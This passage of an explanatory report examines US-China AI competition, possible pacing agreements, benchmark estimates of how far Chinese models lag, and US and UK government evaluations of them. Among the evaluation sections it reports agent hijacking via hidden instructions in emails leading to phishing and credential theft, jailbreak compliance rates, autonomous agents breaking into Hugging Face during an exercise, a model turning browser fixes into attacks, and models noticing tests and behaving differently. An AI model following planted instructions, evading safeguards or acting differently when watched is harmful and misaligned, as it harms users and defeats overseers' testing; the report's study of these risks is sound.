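# US-China AI competition, the spread of Chinese models, and the prospects for an agreement on the pace of AI development

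## What the two countries compete over, and what an agreement on pace would be

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the strongest systems, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and both governments treat AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and to set up a line for reporting serious incidents. Neither has publicly committed to developing AI more slowly, though the heads of some American AI companies argued for a slower pace that autumn. A common reply in Washington is that the United States cannot slow down because China is too close behind and has been too successful at getting its models used around the world.

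### The developers, and two ways of releasing a model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. In the United States, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) build most of them, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also competing. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and a handful of startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI and MiniMax are also startups. The AI businesses of the six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But in January 2025 DeepSeek startled investors by releasing a model that rivalled the best American ones and claiming to have trained it for $6 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

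The leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models, which stay on computers the developer controls. Most leading Chinese developers instead publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numerical parameters set in training, and run or modify the model on suitable hardware. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared using a closed model to going to a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. He added that many "open" models are not open in the way that open-source software is, since a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data. The difference between closed and open-weight models matters for an agreement between governments because a company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people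 have already copied.

Chinese firms have practical reasons for giving their models away. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions gaining exposure and attracting investors and talent. It also mentions the shortage of chips, which makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. If other people run the model on their own machines, the developer needs fewer chips to serve users.

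Google and OpenAI also offer smaller open-weight models, though, and Chinese developers may not release all of their models openly. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes how Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, put frontier ones through a security review, and keep the most sensitive models for domestic use.

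### Four different races

The AI race between the United States and China is at least four contests, and the same country does not lead in all of them. President Trump treated it as one contest when he declared on 13 September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," a remark that opens The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, objected on the same podcast as Edelman that the idea of an AI race "flattens everything".

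The United States leads the contest for the best model. The usual measure of its lead is the lag, the time between when the leading country's models first reach a level of capability and when the other country's models reach it. Most estimates put the lag at six or seven months. One disputed reason it is not longer is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

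The United States also leads in compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which analysts count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The United States tries to keep the gap wide with export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that the controls of October 2022 covered the most powerful training chips and the equipment for making chips. Chinese developers have made up part of the shortfall by renting remote access to chips in data centres, often in third countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules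 on such rentals.

Which country leads in use depends on the measure. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives there when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published *Two Loops* (2026). But downloads don't measure adoption, the actual use of a model by people, firms or governments. By 80,000 Hours' figures, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice that number every week. AI is also used less visibly inside factories, hospitals and vehicles, and Chan thinks this is what Beijing mostly wants. He calls Chinese policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence,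 is a system that could do any mental task a human can.

Military use is the hardest area of competition to judge because armed forces do not publish test scores. Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China has a structural advantage because the state requires commercial firms to share technology with the military, while American agencies buy slowly and lack early access to the newest models. Their argument is about institutions and does not establish that Chinese forces have better AI.

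Kahl and Mitre themselves count five races. They split use into the home economy and the global market, and add a "race to the bottom" in which both sides cut corners on safety. However one divides the field, a limit on the pace of development would directly affect the first two contests, over models and compute, and would leave most military and commercial use of existing models alone. Zilan Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the American debate conflates these contests. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people cite as proof that it will catch up, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that power into compute.

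Qian is persuasive on the inputs, but the argument about use is less settled. Kahl and Mitre hold that being first to the frontier may not prove decisive and that whoever uses the technology best will win. If so, a few months' lead matters less than Washington supposes, and giving some of it up should do less harm. Others accept the same premise but conclude that America must not relax at the frontier, because that is the one contest it is clearly winning.

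### A ladder of possible agreements

Possible agreements on AI can be ranked by how much they would demand, from a yearly meeting to a cap on what laboratories may build.

The least demanding form of agreement is an exchange of views, which binds nobody and requires only officials who will meet and describe what worries them. The two governments now have a forum for this, which Washington calls the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue, according to official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to a future machine that outthinks humanity. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that a conversation about how each side sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit".

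Incident notification requires more of the two governments. The September agreement provides for an incident channel, through which they would communicate about serious AI incidents. One such incident occurred earlier in 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If the target had been Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and someone with technical training must staff the line. It is also unclear what counts as an "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor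 Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

A more ambitious step would be to share testing practices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This requires competent testers. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Britain's equivalent is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each party would also have to reveal some of what it knows how to test for, which is awkward when the test concerns a skill such as breaking into computer networks. The two systems also inspect different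 things. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing place inside a laboratory while a model is in training, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

Limits on particular uses would be the first real restraint. After the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this. For such a limit to work, the two countries would have to specify which decisions it covers, and each would need some reason to believe that the other's commanders observe it. Even a strict limit on use would not restrict how powerful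 developers make their models or how fast they build them.

The most ambitious kind of agreement is a pacing agreement, under which both countries would limit how fast advanced AI is developed, for example by a pause or a cap on training compute. People use "pacing" to mean different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he does not mean halting training. His proposal starts with outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to global coordination, as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). ChinaTalk counts limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as pacing. It does not count a rule that makes companies hold finished models back for longer, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies.

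An agreement at this level would demand much more. The parties would have to choose a quantity to limit, impose the limit on private companies with a great deal of money at stake, and cover chips that those companies rent abroad. Above all, they would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. A government can join a conversation without trusting the other side, but it would be reckless to hold back its own laboratories without that trust. In remarks that The Straits Times carried before the November summit, Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

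The rungs are ranked by difficulty, but the two countries don't have to take them in that order. They reached a spoken understanding on military decisions before any known exchange of testing methods.

### The claim, and its rival

The case that China's position stands in the way of the top rung has four steps:

1. The lag between American and Chinese models is short.
2. Chinese models are in wide use around the world.
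3. These facts raise the cost of slowing down, or lower its value.
4. A pacing agreement is therefore unlikely, or would be weak if it came.

The first two steps are matters of measurement, and most of the dispute is about the third. The argument against slowing down is that the US could lose its lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Amodei wants a slower pace but accepts a version of this argument, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Wide use of Chinese models makes slowing down riskier for the US if, as the USCC argues, adoption feeds back into better models. It also makes an agreement on new development less valuable, because the agreement would not cover the weights already in circulation, which people in any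 country can go on modifying.

Sacks's argument, however, is about the United States slowing down alone. Under an agreement that both sides keep, China slows down too, and a short lag does not by itself hurt the United States. But a short lag leaves less time to detect cheating. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued at its old speed, the follower would catch up after about as long as the lag, so inspectors would have to detect the breach sooner than that. ChinaTalk doubts that the follower could keep its old speed. Chinese laboratories gain a good deal from following American ones, through distillation and through methods that others have already proved, and they would gain less if the American laboratories slowed down. On this view, the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

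Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Without one, no measurement of China's lag could show that it was safe to slow down. It is also unclear whether a longer lead would make an agreement more likely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which, as VOA reported, complicates any talks. But a United States with a comfortable lead could regulate its own companies without asking China for anything, which is roughly what ChinaTalk recommends.

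The rival claim is that a competitor that is close behind and exposed to the same dangers has its own reasons to want limits. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026) describes parallel fears in the two capitals. American officials suspect that entities in China could obtain advanced American models and use them to attack critical infrastructure in the United States, while Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use advanced models to attack China's networks. Official Chinese guidance now mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. In a July speech that also urged support for open source, Xi warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" (CNAS, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues from the American side that Washington cannot keep computing power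 from China forever, so it will eventually face a second powerful developer and should cooperate with it on risks that could hurt everyone.

These are good reasons for the more limited forms of agreement. Kahl and Mitre invoke the guardrails that Washington and Moscow built around their nuclear rivalry, but recommend only "narrow" cooperation, beginning with sharing information on incidents and safety practices. Fear of an accident is less likely to persuade a country to accept a cap, especially the country in second place. A cap might suit Beijing by stopping the Americans from pulling further ahead, especially if AI systems begin to do most of the work of building their successors. But Beijing might equally see it as a way to keep China second.

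## How far behind Chinese models are on benchmarks

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and observers disagreed about how much it narrowed the American lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Moonshot AI's own release post, *Kimi K3*, said the model still trailed the strongest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), calculated a lag of about five months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people trust and how they convert scores into time.

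### From a score to a number of months

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks on which developers and outside testers score models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))). Epoch chooses the values of C, D and s together so that the formula matches the scores it has collected as closely as possible. This fit also determines how much each benchmark counts. A model needs only four benchmark results to get an ECI score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, at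 150.

A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first American model to score at least as high. K3 scores 157.33 in the table that Epoch AI built from its data of 1 September 2026. The American record rose to 156.22 on 5 February, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and to 158.55 on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro. K3 came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, so its lag is about 4.4 months. Because K3's score falls between those two records, the lag could also be counted from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-holder it beat, which gives 5.3 months.

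K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. At the low end, K3 would match a level that American models reached seven months earlier, and at the high end, a level they reached less than three months earlier. Scores also change after a model comes out, because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost two points between the December 2025 and September 2026 tables, equivalent to more than a month and a half of lag.

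Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives another estimate of the lag. Epoch's latest estimate of that rate is 14 points a year, and earlier ones were about 15. On the day K3 came out, Fable 5 held the American record at 162.48, about 5 points higher. At 15 points a year, that gap is about 4 months, close to the 4.4 months from counting days. This method doesn't need an American model with a score matching K3's, but it assumes steady progress.

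The estimated lag depends heavily on the date, and is lowest in the week of a big Chinese release. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at a level American models had passed seven months earlier. The next day, K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch's data had beaten K3, so the lag had grown back to almost six months.

All of these figures look backwards, from a Chinese model to the American one it matches. One can also start from an American record and wait for a Chinese model to reach it. These waits follow from the release dates and scores in Epoch's September table:

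| American record | Score | Date | First Chinese model to reach it | Date | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 147.51 | 10 Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 7 Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
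| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 5 Mar 2026 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | – | More than 5.9 |

The seven completed waits average about seven months. They seem to be getting shorter, but I would not infer a trend from so few.

The later rows also make China look closer than it is, because they leave out the American records that no Chinese model had yet matched. The wait for a Chinese model to match an American record, rather than the backward-looking lag, is roughly the time inspectors would have to catch a breach of a pacing agreement.

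### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Epoch AI's own estimate of the gap between the two countries is also seven months. It covers 2023 to December 2025, when the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the best American model had scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap was the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4.

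Shorter estimates usually come from a different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. In October 2025, Epoch AI put open models 3 months behind on average. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the comparison in May 2026 and found an average gap of 4 months, or 8 points, since January.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but these figures don't exactly measure China's lag, because they also count American open models and some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. In July 2024 the best open model on Epoch's index was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 128.97, while the best Chinese model had 125.34. A Llama model was also the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

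The rule for "catching up" makes a larger difference. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because it can count a model as level even when it is probably worse. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from 4 months to 6, close to the estimate for China.

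### The same models on the Artificial Analysis index

Chinese models look much closer on the Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, against 57 for the three leading American models (Open Source For You, *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*). In June, GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

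Those two pairs of scores come from different versions of the index, 4.0 and 4.1, and are comparable only within a version. The drop from 54 to 51 therefore does not mean that Chinese models got worse. GPT-5.4 scored 57 on version 4.0 and about 51 on version 4.1, roughly level with GLM-5.2's 51.

K3 entered Artificial Analysis' index in third place, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had come out seven and twelve weeks earlier. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the scores on that index, and of 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch's index, the ECI. GLM-5.2 also trailed by more on Epoch's index, at almost 7 months compared with 3.4 on Artificial Analysis'.

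The most likely reason is that the indexes contain different tests. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and the company sets the weights itself without adjusting for how hard each test is. He calls the index a measure of "everyday usefulness" rather than general capability. That makes it a reasonable guide for businesses choosing a model. Epoch's index is better for judging who could build the most capable and most dangerous systems, though it too is only an average.

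In August, two other Chinese developers came within about two points of K3 on Epoch's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.42, and a revised DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.18, up from 149.24 for the April version. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, which by October was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's separate index of cyber skills.

### Where the gap is wider, and where it closes

Mathematics is a weak spot for Kimi K3. It solved only about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of the hardest expert-level problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In the preliminary results that scaling01 saw, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath.

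According to the same article in The Decoder, K3 was the first Chinese model to top Code Arena's frontend ranking, in which people compare web pages built by the models. K3 had an Elo rating of 1,679 and Fable 5 had 1,631. On the usual Elo scale, this modest lead of 48 points means that people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further gaps from the autumn. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, and open models were about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite its lag in cyber skills. Epoch's researchers got it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers cyber skills.

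The gap nearly disappears on some difficult professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on long tasks in fields such as tax and healthcare. On one of its leaderboards, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, against 22% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol. K3 scored 13.4%, below Claude Sonnet 5. Surge is a vendor grading models on its own test, and all of these models failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, so a difference of about half a point means little.

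### Reasons to think the true gap is larger

Developers can train a model on material that resembles the public benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its ability. Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run WeirdML, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to K3, its lag would be closer to nine months than four and a half.

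That condition is doubtful, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts. The same analysis warns that a host may serve a degraded version of the model, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. K3 also came second on a private test, Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office tasks. But *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that K3 is less impressive in practical use than its scores suggest. K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which is a good reason not to treat the model as a sudden leap.

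American companies also have models that they haven't released. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company gave it a limited launch on 7 April. Epoch's table of records does not include it, but scaling01 puts its ECI score at about 161. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives a lag for Kimi K2.6 of under two months if Mythos is excluded and about six months if it is included.

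Counting from when Mythos was first used inside Anthropic, rather than from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4 Pro, adds only nine days to K3's backward-looking lag. The wait for China to match America's best model changes much more. Based on the Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach Mythos' level around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos' limited launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend points to December 2026. scaling01 adds that American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly before release, which he thinks could hide another month of the gap.

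When Epoch launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, K3's time horizon would be about half of Fable 5's. The difference was smaller on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of agents on professional work. K3 was rated 1,668, above Opus 4.8 and 92 points below Fable 5, which implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

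### Reasons to think it is smaller

Price is the better argument for a smaller gap. A model that is five months behind but much cheaper may do more useful work for the same money. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3's cost on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, as $2.03 per task, half that of GPT-5.6 Sol and about a tenth that of the Claude models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) similarly argues, despite its headline, that many companies and governments would choose a model that performs near the frontier, costs 40% less and runs on their own machines.

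This argument is strong for sales but weaker for the frontier. The price a developer charges is not the same as the cost of running the model, and scaling01 points out that K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a developer with few chips can run fewer copies of it at once. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the number of copies a country can run will matter as well as how good each one is, and neither index measures that number.

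## What government testers found in Chinese models

CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. They give the US government's estimate of how far the models lag, based partly on tests that developers cannot see in advance. They also cover what a capability index leaves out, such as whether a model will help with a crime or repeat propaganda. All predate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late November, Tom's Hardware named Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index.

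### The 2025 results

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. One of the American models performed about as well as DeepSeek across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

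The security results were worse. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training to refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

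Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out that November, and CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It slightly beat GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest. Its censorship varied by language. It agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

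### Cheaper, and harder to hijack

The 2026 evaluations differed from earlier ones on cost and hijacking but still found a gap in capability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind leading US models. It said Chinese models have tended to trail by roughly that much, which is a month more than Epoch's average.

CAISI estimates capability much as Epoch does, but it doesn't fit a separate slope for each benchmark, and it sets equal weights for five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were at least 12 times V4 Pro's.

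DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI's results comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores and ran the weights on its own servers, so a third-party host could not have degraded the model, which is a concern with some other private tests.

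CAISI compared the cost of using V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered close enough in price and ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Because GPT-5.4 mini is a budget model, the result is weak evidence about the price of frontier work.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the fullest of the 2026 evaluations, found that the model's overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, and that its cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

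GLM-5.2 did much better than the 2025 models on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models, though this part of the test covered only one kind of attack.

The model was more likely to refuse harmful requests when they were openly harmful. CAISI sent it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but were not framed as openly malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. CAISI did not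 check whether the biology answers were correct.

These comparisons favour the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them with the extra filters that their developers add to the public versions, but tested the Chinese models without any, which is how they would run on a user's own machine. Z.ai's own service might behave differently. CAISI's choice is sensible for judging misuse, because an attacker who has the weights would not install filters. Such an attacker can also undo a model's training to refuse, so the results show only how easy misuse is for someone who hasn't done that.

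### The British study of cyber skills

Britain's AISI measured the lag differently, by how old a closed model is when an open-weight model matches it at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

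The study had two parts. The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, while the 8 hardest would need someone with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

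The second part used simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over completely, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in cyber skills even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks, and the headline range understates its lag on them. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

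The Chinese models were also cheaper to use. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. At these prices, someone could afford to run a weaker model many times.

AISI warns against using these figures to infer anything about other capabilities, so a four-month lag in hacking does not imply the same lag in biology or AI research. The figures also cannot be used to predict how quickly open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before comparable skills become available without safeguards.

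Kimi K3's results were an early sign that those jumps would be hard to match. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, it reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. However, the simulated network has no defenders, so one success there does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

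### Whether to trust an interested tester

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* drew attention to the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI".

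The 2026 results are a reason to trust the measurements more than the press statements. CAISI reported that one Chinese model had become cheaper than its American rival and that another had resisted every known hijacking attack. Neither finding supports Lutnick's case. CAISI also reached the same conclusion as its British counterpart about GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, using different tests.

What CAISI chooses to publish is a bigger concern. The evaluations have covered different ground each time:

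| Model | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Sep 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Jul 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Jul 2026 | Cyber only | No | No | Cyber only | No |

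None of the three 2026 evaluations tested for censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study it. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why and cited press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments (Khanna 2026). CAISI's leadership has also been unstable, with one head lasting four days in April and his successor resigning in July after three months.

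Newer models may also be harder for any tester to judge. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that can spot a test may behave better in it than it would in use, so good results on refusals and hijacking are less reassuring. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised a similar concern in November, warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Chow's report suggests that American models present the same problem.

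### Bessent's claim about attacks

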